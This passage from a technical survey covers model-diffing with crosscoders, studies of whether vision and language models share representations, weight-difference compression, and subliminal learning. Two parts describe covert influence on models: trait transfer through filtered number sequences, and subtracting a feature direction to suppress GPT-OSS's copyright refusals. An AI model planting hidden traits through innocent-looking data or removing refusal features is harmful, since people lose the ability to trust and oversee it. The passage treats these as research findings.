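| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

Qwen refused to answer the question about Tiananmen Square when its vectors were left unchanged. The researchers also found narrower features in Qwen for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and a feature in GPT-OSS that made the model claim to be ChatGPT. All the features in the table had an exclusivity score of 5. The researchers tested the two political features from the first comparison on 30 prompts each, and each feature's direction had a strong effect in the model it came from and almost none in the other.

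The DeepSeek result does not independently confirm the Qwen result, because the DeepSeek model, as its name suggests, was built on a Qwen3 model. The copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find unexpected differences, because Jiralerspong and Bricken did not know about the copyright mechanism in advance, whereas earlier research had led them to look for political features. The copyright feature controls whether the model refuses, and does not give access to stored text. When they subtracted its direction, GPT-OSS usually invented the requested passage instead of reciting it.

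These features are a small selection, and most reserved features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. To find those that did, Jiralerspong and Bricken asked a language model to flag feature descriptions related to harmful or concerning content, such as censorship or bias, and then tested the flagged features. The findings therefore provide little evidence of how common political differences are among all the differences between the models. They recommend using the crosscoder to produce candidates for further tests.

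The results also vary between training runs, as they do for ordinary SAEs. In three runs with different seeds, the broad Qwen feature appeared every time, while the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese political features each appeared in two. Some of the narrower features also failed to appear when only 1 or 3 per cent of the dictionary was reserved for each model. If a feature is missing from one crosscoder, that is therefore weak evidence that the models do not differ in that respect.

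Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no linearly equivalent direction with the same effect as the Qwen-specific feature. Llama might still represent the same facts about the Chinese Communist Party with several other features, or in a form that a linear map can't translate.

### Comparing models of different sizes

A crosscoder can also include more than two models and several layers of each. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, then looked for groups of layers that tended to use the same features. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the later layers formed another. The smallest model's middle layers grouped separately from those of the two larger models.

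This pattern suggests that larger models develop new representations mainly in their middle layers, while the early and late layers are more similar across model sizes. Lindsey and colleagues had not yet examined which features were responsible. Features were grouped by the lengths of their directions, which were learned under an L1 penalty, so the shrinkage that Minder and colleagues later described could also have exaggerated the separation.

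## Whether vision and language models arrange concepts alike

A photograph of a dog consists of pixels, and the caption "a brown dog on grass" consists of words. An image model and a language model could still place them in corresponding positions, with the photograph near other photographs of dogs and the caption near other captions about dogs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that this correspondence grows as models improve. Under their hypothesis, capable networks move towards one shared representation of the world, even if they differ in design, objective and training data, and even when one learns from images and the other from text. The name refers to Plato's theory that perceived objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

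Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect vision and language models to arrange concepts alike. Few representations serve many tasks at once, so training a model on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations. Larger models are more likely to find a good representation if one exists. Training also favours simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further. In the ideal case, the distance between any two inputs would be the same in two such models.

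The crosscoders in the previous section match single features across models that process the same text. To compare an image model with a language model, researchers instead give photographs to the image model and the matching captions to the language model, then check whether the first arranges the photographs in the same way that the second arranges the captions.

### Two measures of agreement

Neighbour overlap is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all items:

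overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where n is the number of items and N_A(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in model A. Suppose that an image model and two language models each represent six pets by a single number:

| Pet | Image model | Language model 1 | Language model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rex (dog) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bella (dog) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Max (dog) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Tom (cat) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
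| Felix (cat) | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Misty (cat) | 13 | 13 | 100 |

With k = 1, every cat has the same nearest neighbour in the image model and language model 1, but no dog does. Rex, for example, is closest to Bella in the image model and to Max in language model 1. The overlap is therefore 3/6, or 0.5. With k = 2 it rises to 1, because each pet's two nearest neighbours are the other two of its species in both models. Language model 2 has an overlap of 1 with the image model for k = 1, although it places Misty far from all the others.

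Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also takes distances into account. For each model, researchers subtract the average vector from every vector and compute the dot product of every pair, which gives a table K with n rows and n columns. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K_A(i,j) K_B(i,j) / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖).

The image model has a CKA of 0.95 with language model 1 and 0.45 with language model 2, which reverses their order under neighbour overlap at k = 1. The wide gap between dogs and cats largely determines the first score, so exchanging Bella and Max hardly changes it. One misplaced cat lowers the second score by more than half. Two models can therefore have a high CKA despite arranging individuals differently, or a perfect neighbour overlap despite large differences in distance.

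Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia and set k to 10. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better had a higher overlap with image models. But the overlap was low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured an overlap of 0.135 on this collection for the language model OpenLLaMA 3B and DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. On average, these two models share between one and two of an item's ten neighbours, about 14 times the level expected by chance. The case for convergence rested on the upward trend, but Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues saw only a "very weak trend" with CKA.

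### Chance agreement in wide and deep networks

Similarity scores can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces this to the width of the vectors and the number of layers.

If someone pairs each caption with a random image, a good measure should give a score near zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA under random pairing as

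√(P_A P_B) / (n − 1),

where P is the effective number of dimensions over which a model's vectors spread. With 1,024 items, two models with 50 effective dimensions each score 0.05 on average, and two with 300 each score 0.29. Wider networks can spread their vectors over more dimensions, which raises their CKA without any real agreement.

The chance level of neighbour overlap for n items is k/(n − 1) at any width, because under random pairing each of an item's k neighbours in one model has that probability of being among its k neighbours in the other. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

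Keeping the highest score over all pairs of layers adds to the problem. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 32-layer models allow 1,024. The highest of 1,024 chance scores tends to be larger than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with null calibration, which repeats the whole procedure on shuffled data. They put the captions in a random order, use the same order for every layer, compute all the scores again and keep the highest. After many shuffles, they set a threshold c that a chance result has at most a 5 per cent probability of exceeding. If s is the score with the correct pairing, the calibrated score is

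max(0, (s − c) / (1 − c)).

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes a calibrated score of (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20. Perfect agreement stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. In tests on random vectors, raw scores grew with width and depth while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The method still detected a relationship when the researchers deliberately added one.

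Gröger and colleagues then recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of image and language models on the original 1,024 items and measured how closely each score followed the language models' capability ranking. The correlation fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 afterwards for linear CKA, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. The models' representations therefore matched to some extent in which items are close to each other, but not in how close they are.

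These results led Gröger and colleagues to propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on overall geometry. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis and follows from it, because two models with the same distances must have the same neighbours.

### Larger collections and finer distinctions

Neighbour overlap also depends on how many items are searched. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10 neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers' filter had missed.

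In a collection of 1,024, an item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1 per cent of all items, and some may have little to do with it. Among 15 million items, the ten nearest are much more similar to it, so the models must make finer distinctions to agree. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. The image model may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in a different pose. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match. When the researchers increased the number of neighbours with the size of the collection, so that it always covered 1 per cent of the items, the overlap between the models' neighbours stayed stable.

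Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large collections. Because models of the same kind agree on many fine distinctions, these distinctions are not just noise. Image models and language models each arrange concepts consistently at a fine scale, but their arrangements differ from each other.

The link between overlap and capability also depends on scale. In a collection of a million items, better language models no longer had a clearly higher overlap with DINOv2 at k = 10, but they did when k was 1 per cent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original collection. Overlap levelled off among models that do well on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The newer models' average predicted their overlap more accurately than a line fitted to the older models. The upward trend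 in overlap partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

Some of the disagreement comes from the measure. An image can have many good captions, each of which may also fit many other images. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions for each image, the overlap between the models' nearest neighbours fell, although the models had not changed. A caption's nearest neighbour was now often another caption of the same image, while an image's nearest neighbour was still a different image.

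Koepke and colleagues studied where image and language models differ, using ImageNet photographs with long captions written by a language model. Besides CKA, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks the distances between all pairs of items in each model and correlates the two rankings. The table compares image–language scores with scores between two image models.

| Measure | Difference that lowers the score | Image–language score relative to two image models |
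|---|---|---|
| CKA | A different broad layout | 83–92% |
| RSA over all images | A different ranking of all distances | 51–58% |
| RSA within each class | A different ranking among members of one class | 77–85% |

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but organise the details differently. Their analysis of single directions supports this. Agreement was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three main directions of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. But the division between coarse structure and detail doesn't neatly match the division between classes and their members. When they replaced every class by its average, image–language RSA was 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. The relative agreement among members of a single class was about the same.

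Missing information in the captions explains only part of the gap. Longer captions raised the agreement between vision and language models only up to about 100 to 250 words, and it remained well below the agreement between two image models.

### Shared neighbours at different distances

CKA covers the whole collection and uses distances, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances, as well as versions of both measures that include them.

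Their global measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. In the pet example, the image model's tree is Rex–Bella–Max–Tom–Felix–Misty, and language model 1's is Rex–Max–Bella–Tom–Felix–Misty. The trees share three of their five links (Bella–Max, Tom–Felix and Felix–Misty), so the tree overlap is 0.6.

You et al. used the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration as Gröger et al. Tree overlap, like neighbour overlap, generally increased with model size, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

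They then required the distances to match as well. Each shared neighbour or link between items i and j counts only with the weight

exp(−|log d_A(i,j) − log d_B(i,j)| / τ),

where d is the distance in each model after rescaling and τ sets the tolerance. If the two distances differ by 10 per cent, the link keeps 91 per cent of its weight at τ = 1, 39 per cent at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. Some loss is therefore inevitable. At τ = 0.1, neighbour overlap kept 39 per cent of its original value and tree overlap 35 per cent. At τ = 0.01, both kept under 6 per cent. The more important result is that scores also rose less with model size as the tolerance became stricter. You and colleagues found the same pattern with videos and text. What models have in common is thus mainly which items belong together, while the distances between those items remain specific to each model.

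Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for this pattern. Building on the linear representation hypothesis from the first section, they suppose that each object has only a few attributes, which are the same for all models, but whose weights and directions depend on the model and its training. Objects that share many attributes would then be neighbours in any good model, though their exact distance would depend on the weights. In support of this, the researchers trained SAEs on different models and found that the SAE features were typically more similar across models than the original vectors.

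Common words have more similar neighbours in different language and text-embedding models than rare words do. Differences between models seem to shrink roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, as the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Part of what looks specific to a model may therefore be estimation error, which more training data would reduce.

Different training objectives can also produce different distances between concepts. Shi and colleagues studied an idealised setting in which two learners with different objectives learn the same relationships. With enough data, the two sets of distances had the same order but different values. But in real image networks trained with the same two objectives, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs of runs. The pretrained image and language models did not fit the idealised result either, because a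 more general stretching of the distances explained almost none of the mismatch left after simple rescaling and shifting.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Shi and colleagues argue that the studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strength. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every neighbour and every link in the spanning tree. The reverse is not true, as with language model 2 in the example. The Platonic hypothesis predicts the strongest kind of agreement, but its main evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest tests.

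They attribute the fall in larger collections at least partly to a change of scale. On collections of 256 to 16,384 photographs with captions, the typical neighbour overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap by about a third, compared with about 14 per cent for pairs of image models and under 1 per cent for two Pythia models trained from different seeds. This confirms that comparing a fixed number of neighbours, k, tests finer distinctions in larger collections. Image and language models still lose agreement much faster than models of the same kind, which is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' main finding.

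Overlap between spanning trees is weak evidence for global convergence, because it mostly repeats the result for nearest neighbours. Every spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the example, all three shared links are of this type, while the link that joins the dogs to the cats differs. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links make up about 88 per cent of the links shared by image and language models. The remaining shared links were more numerous than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but showed no established trend with model size.

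They object that Gröger and colleagues' calibration can turn an upward trend into a downward one. Suppose the highest CKA rises from 0.40 for a small language model to 0.50 for a larger one, while the chance threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The calibrated score then falls from 0.20 to 0.17. This can happen because the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, and they may not be the layers that agree most.

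Shi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA over all layers, averaged over 17 image models. A correlation of 1 means the highest CKA always rises with model size.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

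In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the threshold, so the trend survived. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. Calibrating a maximum over layers could therefore explain why Gröger and colleagues saw the trend disappear.

This neither establishes global convergence nor rules it out. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, which can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect trend has at least a one in six probability of arising by chance. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, a reversal Shi and colleagues had not predicted. Trends also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activations before setting all vectors to the same length. When Shi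 and colleagues did not limit extreme activations for BLOOMZ, the trend at the middle layers changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

### Untrained networks that agree more than trained ones

Calibration with shuffled data tests whether two models are related at all, but not whether training made them similar. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 trained language models with untrained versions with random weights. On 800 reasoning problems, the untrained networks had an average CKA similarity of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones.

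The high chance level of CKA can't fully explain why untrained networks scored higher than trained ones, because they also scored higher on neighbour overlap (0.592 versus 0.435). With k = 5 and 800 problems, chance would give an overlap of only 0.006. All the networks read the same problems, so two texts with similar wording may receive similar vectors even before training. Shuffling the texts for one network would also destroy this similarity, so the untrained networks would still score far above the shuffled baseline.

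Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common architecture, and that training makes them more different. Showing that training makes models converge therefore requires an untrained baseline as well as a shuffled one. Their result does not directly apply to comparisons between image and language models. The inputs to these models have no wording or pixels in common, so there is much less reason to expect untrained networks of the two kinds to be similar.

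Usama and Chang also found that the similarity between models' representations varied across layers. They divided each network at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Representations were also more similar on problems that most models got wrong than on those that most got right (0.897 compared with 0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. High similarity is therefore not evidence that models reached the correct answer in the same way.

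### Exchanging layers and translating vectors

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's vectors, whereas CKA and neighbour overlap only compare how the vectors are arranged. Researchers connect the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, freeze both parts, and train only a simple connecting layer, often a linear map. If the combined network performs almost as well as the originals, the first network's vectors contain the information the second needs, in a form the connecting layer can translate.

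Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that early layers of image networks are more interchangeable than later ones, according to Koepke and colleagues. Usama and Chang report that more recent stitching experiments also succeed with early to middle layers and fail with late ones, which fits the fall in CKA across their language models. Other researchers have connected frozen image encoders to language models with a learned linear map. The language model can then use information from images, although it learned its own vectors from text alone.

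Successful stitching doesn't imply matching distances, because the connecting layer can rotate and stretch the vectors. Shi and colleagues showed this with linear autoencoders, which use one linear map to compress an input and a second to reconstruct it. As with the word vectors in the first section, the second map can undo any stretching by the first. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of training runs met the researchers' standards for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, at any finite number of training examples. With the penalty, agreement became reliable from 4,096 examples. Some differences between models are therefore arbitrary because later layers undo them, and stitching is designed to ignore these differences.

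In a simpler functional test, Usama and Chang trained a linear probe to predict from one model's vectors whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe used changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' answers. This is weak evidence that the models share a signal and even weaker evidence that they rely on it.

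Stitching trains the connection between two networks by giving both the same inputs. Jha and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder task of translating text embeddings, the vectors that represent whole texts, from one model's space to another's without any pairs of matching vectors. Their method relies on cycle consistency, the principle that a vector translated into the other space and back should return to its starting point.

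Requiring every vector to return to its starting point after a round trip isn't enough to identify the right translation. A translator that swaps dogs and cats in one direction and swaps them again on the way back meets that requirement. The two collections must also have similar shapes. If three texts form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 in both models, only one way of matching them preserves all the distances. If the triangle has equal sides, all six ways do, so the distances can't show which is correct.

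Successfully matching images with text without known pairs is thus evidence that the two models have similar geometry, whereas stitching can work without it. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings and do not extend to realistic collections of images and text. They cite a study that matched images with text without any known pairs, but only on collections with 100 categories. A similar broad layout may be enough to match "dog" with "dog" there, but matching one photograph with its own caption among millions requires similar fine arrangements, and those differ between image and language models.

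Additional training can create agreement between image and language models that the original models lack. *Escaping Plato's Cave* describes a method that trains small networks on top of separate image and language models so that their outputs match. The method reduced errors by up to 80 per cent relative to other alignment methods, or by up to 10 percentage points in absolute terms. These results show that the two models contain enough common information to build a shared space, but the added networks learn that space from matched examples.

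## Many trained models stored as one base and small differences

Developers rarely train a large model from scratch for every new task. They usually take a base model that someone has trained on general data and train it a little further, which is called fine-tuning. Each weight matrix of the new model is then

W_fine = W_base + Δ,

where Δ is the change made by fine-tuning. A company with a hundred models fine-tuned from one base can store W_base once and a separate Δ for each model. The base is the shared part and Δ is the individual remainder. The individuals here are whole models, and the numbers are their weights instead of the activations that the previous section compared.

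A full Δ has as many numbers as W_fine, so this split saves space only if Δ is simpler than the weights themselves.

### Differences of low rank

*LoRA* (2021) gives the example of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, so keeping a separate copy for every task is extremely expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the base weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the difference:

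W = W_base + (α/r) B A.

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the change. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together contain 131,072, which is 0.78 per cent of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the layer's inputs and outputs, so rank 8 would need half as many.

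The saving comes from restricting what the difference can do. For an input x, the layer's output changes in proportion to B(Ax). The matrix A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and the matrix B turns those 16 into changes to the 4,096 outputs. Fine-tuning can therefore change the layer's response to at most 16 independent directions in its input.

On GPT-3, LoRA cut trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 but training memory by only a factor of 3, because the base model still has to be in memory. LoRA matched or exceeded the quality of full fine-tuning on the four model families tested. A later section covers the same idea applied to people, with a few weights for each user.

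### One bit for each weight

*BitDelta* (2024) simplifies Δ without making it low rank. It starts from a fully fine-tuned model and stores only the sign of each number in Δ, along with one scale for the whole matrix. If four numbers in Δ are 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, their average size is 0.2, and the stored version is 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. Using the average size as the scale minimizes the squared error, which is 0.02 here, compared with 0.18 if Δ is discarded.

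For the matrix above, the signs take 2.1 megabytes, while the full difference takes 33.6 megabytes at 16 bits per number. A rank-16 difference needs only 0.26 megabytes at the same precision, but one-bit storage also works for changes that don't have low rank.

*BitDelta* then adjusts the scales so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the original fine-tuned model. The compressed model scored within 1 to 2 points of the original on tests of truthfulness and school mathematics. Later experiments in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) found that even slightly wrong scales can reduce performance, and that using several bits per number improves it.

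### Directions shared by hundreds of models

These methods compress each model's difference separately. The differences may also have something in common, in which case it would be enough to store the common part once. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, propose that networks of the same design use nearly the same few directions in the weights of each layer, even after training on unrelated tasks. They analysed these collections, among others:

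| Models | Number | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, one per language task | 500 | One base model |
| LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion XL, mostly for visual styles | About 300 | One base model |
| Vision transformers (image classifiers) | About 500 | Described as fine-tuned; number of bases not stated |
| LLaMA3-8B language models | 50 | Fine-tuned from released LLaMA3 models |
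| GPT-2 language models | 177 | Mixed |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 9 | Trained separately from scratch |
| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | Mostly trained from scratch |

The researchers extract the directions one layer at a time. Each Mistral adapter has rank 16, so its A matrix for a given layer has 16 rows, and 500 adapters together provide 8,000. They subtract the average row and apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. They keep the leading directions and describe each row as the average plus a weighted sum of them. Only the weights in this sum, called coefficients, are specific to an individual model.

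Suppose the average row is (1, 1, 1) and the only shared direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new model has the row (4, 5, 1.5). Subtracting the average gives (3, 4, 0.5), and the dot product with the shared direction is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The new row is stored as the single number 5, which the decoder turns back into (4, 5, 1), losing the 0.5 in the third position.

Kaushik and colleagues found most of the information in the Mistral adapters in 16 or fewer directions in every layer, and the top 16 directions accounted for most of the variance in the vision transformers. If each row of A has 4,096 numbers, using 16 directions reduces each adapter's A matrix from 65,536 numbers to 16 × 16 = 256 coefficients. With the shared directions and the average included, the storage needed for 500 such matrices would shrink by a factor of about 166. The reported reduction for the whole collection is a factor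 of 19, so the stored version probably used more than 16 directions.

### Accuracy and storage

The researchers tested whether the compressed models still work by replacing the original weights with the reconstructed ones. "New" in the table means that the model was not used to find the directions.

| Models tested | Measure | Original | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, included | Accuracy | 94.4% | 94.1% |
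| Vision transformers, new | Accuracy | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained from scratch, new | Accuracy | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| Mistral adapters, new | Overlap with reference answers | 73.7 | 72.3 |

The two vision transformer results each come from only four or five models. The Mistral result used directions from 450 adapters. The score was 55.8 with directions from 50 adapters and already 71.9 with 250.

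The vision transformers took up 150 gigabytes and the LLaMA3 models 1.6 terabytes. Kaushik and colleagues report that their method reduces both by a factor of more than 100, leaving out the first and last layers, which differ between tasks. The fifty LLaMA3 models would then fit into less than 16 gigabytes, although a single original takes up 32. One full base plus a small difference for each model would take up more than that, so the base weights themselves would have to be highly compressible.

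The evidence for LLaMA3 is that a few directions account for most of the variance, but models reconstructed from those directions may still perform poorly. In the test with ResNet-50 models trained from scratch, reconstruction from directions that kept 60 per cent of the variance reduced accuracy from 81.0 to 62.7 per cent, even for models included in the analysis. Keeping 95 per cent preserved almost all of the accuracy.

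The shared directions can also reduce how many numbers must be trained in a new model. The researchers kept the directions fixed and trained only the coefficients of a vision transformer, about 10,000 numbers instead of 86 million. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 90.1 per cent, compared with 92.8 per cent after full training. The gap was much larger on a collection of flower photographs, where accuracy was 90.1 per cent, compared with 98.8 per cent after full training.

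Discarding the individual coefficients lowers accuracy. Kaushik and colleagues combined eight fine-tuned vision transformers using shared directions and separate coefficients for each task, and kept 83.5 per cent of the separate models' accuracy on average. The best of six established merging methods, which produce a single set of weights for all eight tasks, kept 68.0 per cent. But the shared-direction version has to be told which coefficients to use.

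### How much a common starting point explains

Kaushik and colleagues claim that the shared directions appear regardless of how the weights were initialised. Most of their models can't be used to test this, because fine-tuned models get most of their weights from a base model. All 500 Mistral adapters are for the same base model, and the LLaMA3 models all derive from Meta's released weights. They describe the vision transformers as having varied initialisations, but also list them as fine-tuned, and many have names that include "vit-base-patch16-224", the name of a public Google model.

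The number of models also overstates the number of independent cases. Of the roughly 200 GPT-2 models on the published list, more than 100 come from one user account and have nearly identical names.

When models share a base, some of their accuracy after reconstruction comes from that base, in either version of the method. The simpler version subtracts one average row (or column) from the whole matrix. This leaves most of W_base in the data, so the leading directions may just describe the structure of the base. Another version subtracts the average matrix across models, which is close to W_base if they all started there, and then adds it back in full to every reconstruction.

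LoRA adapters contain only the difference, so this objection doesn't apply to them, but they have a related problem. A usually starts with random numbers and B with zeros. If the 500 training runs used the same seed, all their A matrices for a given layer started with the same 16 rows and so shared those directions before any training. But this can't explain shared directions in B, and the improvement from 50 to 250 adapters suggests that the method also finds something the adapters learned.

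Another difficulty, which Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge, is that an adapter's difference BA can be split into B and A in many ways, so two adapters that make identical changes to the model can have different factors. The directions they found describe the stored factors, so analysing the differences themselves would be a more robust test.

Chance alone can't account for the results. In 8,000 rows of 4,096 independent random numbers, the leading 16 directions would hold only about 1 per cent of the variance. Mistral adapters rebuilt from directions outside the leading ones also performed much worse. But these comparisons can't separate what the models learned independently from what they inherited, because models with a common base would pass both tests. A stronger control would use the same number of directions from the base model or from untrained networks.

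The nine ResNet-50 models are better evidence, since they were trained independently. Their neurons are in arbitrary orders, as the first section explained, so there was little reason to expect their raw weights to line up. Yet a model left out of the analysis kept most of its accuracy. Adapting a ResNet-50 within the directions took far more coefficients than adapting the vision transformer, about 2.1 million compared with 10,000, at the 80 per cent variance level used in the table. The two networks differ in design, so this comparison is rough.

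The StyleGAN2 result is less surprising than it looks. The analysis treated each 3 by 3 image filter as a vector of nine numbers, and such vectors can have at most nine independent directions. Researchers have also long known that the first layers of image networks tend to learn similar filters for edges and stripes.

The paper includes a theorem about how accurately one can estimate shared directions from a limited number of models, but Kaushik and colleagues state that it doesn't prove that a small set of shared directions exists. They leave experiments that isolate single factors to future work. They also cite a 2026 study of mixture-of-experts layers by Han and colleagues, which shares two authors with their paper. The layers' behavior was concentrated in a few directions although their weights had nearly full rank, so a layer's behavior can have a simple structure even when its weights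 don't.

There is fairly good evidence that adapters for one base model share a limited set of directions. The evidence that networks converge on the same directions from any starting point comes from a few small collections of models, and those collections compress much less well.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If fine-tuned models depend so heavily on their base, the same training data may affect models with different bases differently. Cloud and colleagues found a striking example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

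1. An instruction tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers remove any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often named the teacher's animal, although its training data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It occurred mostly when the teacher and student had the same or a closely matched starting point. The numbers therefore change the student's preference only because of the weights it starts with, not because they contain a general code for "cat" that would work on any model.

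The theoretical argument concerns a single small training step. Let θ be the common starting weights and θ + Δ the teacher's weights. For any input, let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the outputs change with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about JΔ. A student that starts at θ and takes one step towards the teacher's output, measured by squared error, changes its weights by

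s = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with the teacher's difference is

s · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from Δ, whatever the input is about.

Suppose a model has two weights, and its output on a number sequence is the first weight plus twice the second, so J = (1, 2). The teacher's preference comes from raising the first weight by 0.3, which raises its output by 0.3. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.3 × (1, 2) = (0.03, 0.06). Its first weight moves a tenth as far as the teacher's did, and its second weight also changes, although the teacher's did not. A student with a different starting point would have different derivatives, and its output would already differ from the teacher's for unrelated reasons, so its step could point in any direction relative to Δ.

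This argument doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. The dot product can be zero, and real students take many steps on sampled numbers instead of one small step towards the teacher's exact output. A common base also isn't enough in practice, since Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect depended strongly on the rank of the LoRA difference. The table shows how often the student's answers mentioned wolves after training on 10,000 sequences from a wolf-loving teacher. The rate was 8.9 per cent before training.

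| LoRA rank | Answers with "wolf" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 9.1% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 16 | 22.0% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 64 | 46.3% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 256 | 22.0% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. With full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, the effect disappeared. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. They suggest that at some ranks, the student can best imitate the teacher's digits by adopting the preference that influenced them. With a larger difference, the student may be able to match the digits in other ways.

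That conclusion is well supported for the open models tested, but it may not extend to the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't publish details of how its fine-tuning service works. It does show that the theoretical argument is an incomplete explanation, since the argument also applies to full fine-tuning.

The trait took up only a small part of the student's difference. At ranks below 64, keeping only the strongest rank-one component of each BA recovered most of the effect. The effect also depended on the prompt. During training, the student's input began with Qwen's default introduction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". When tested with the same introduction, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers, compared with 19.9 per cent with an introduction that named ChatGPT and 12.9 per cent with no introduction.

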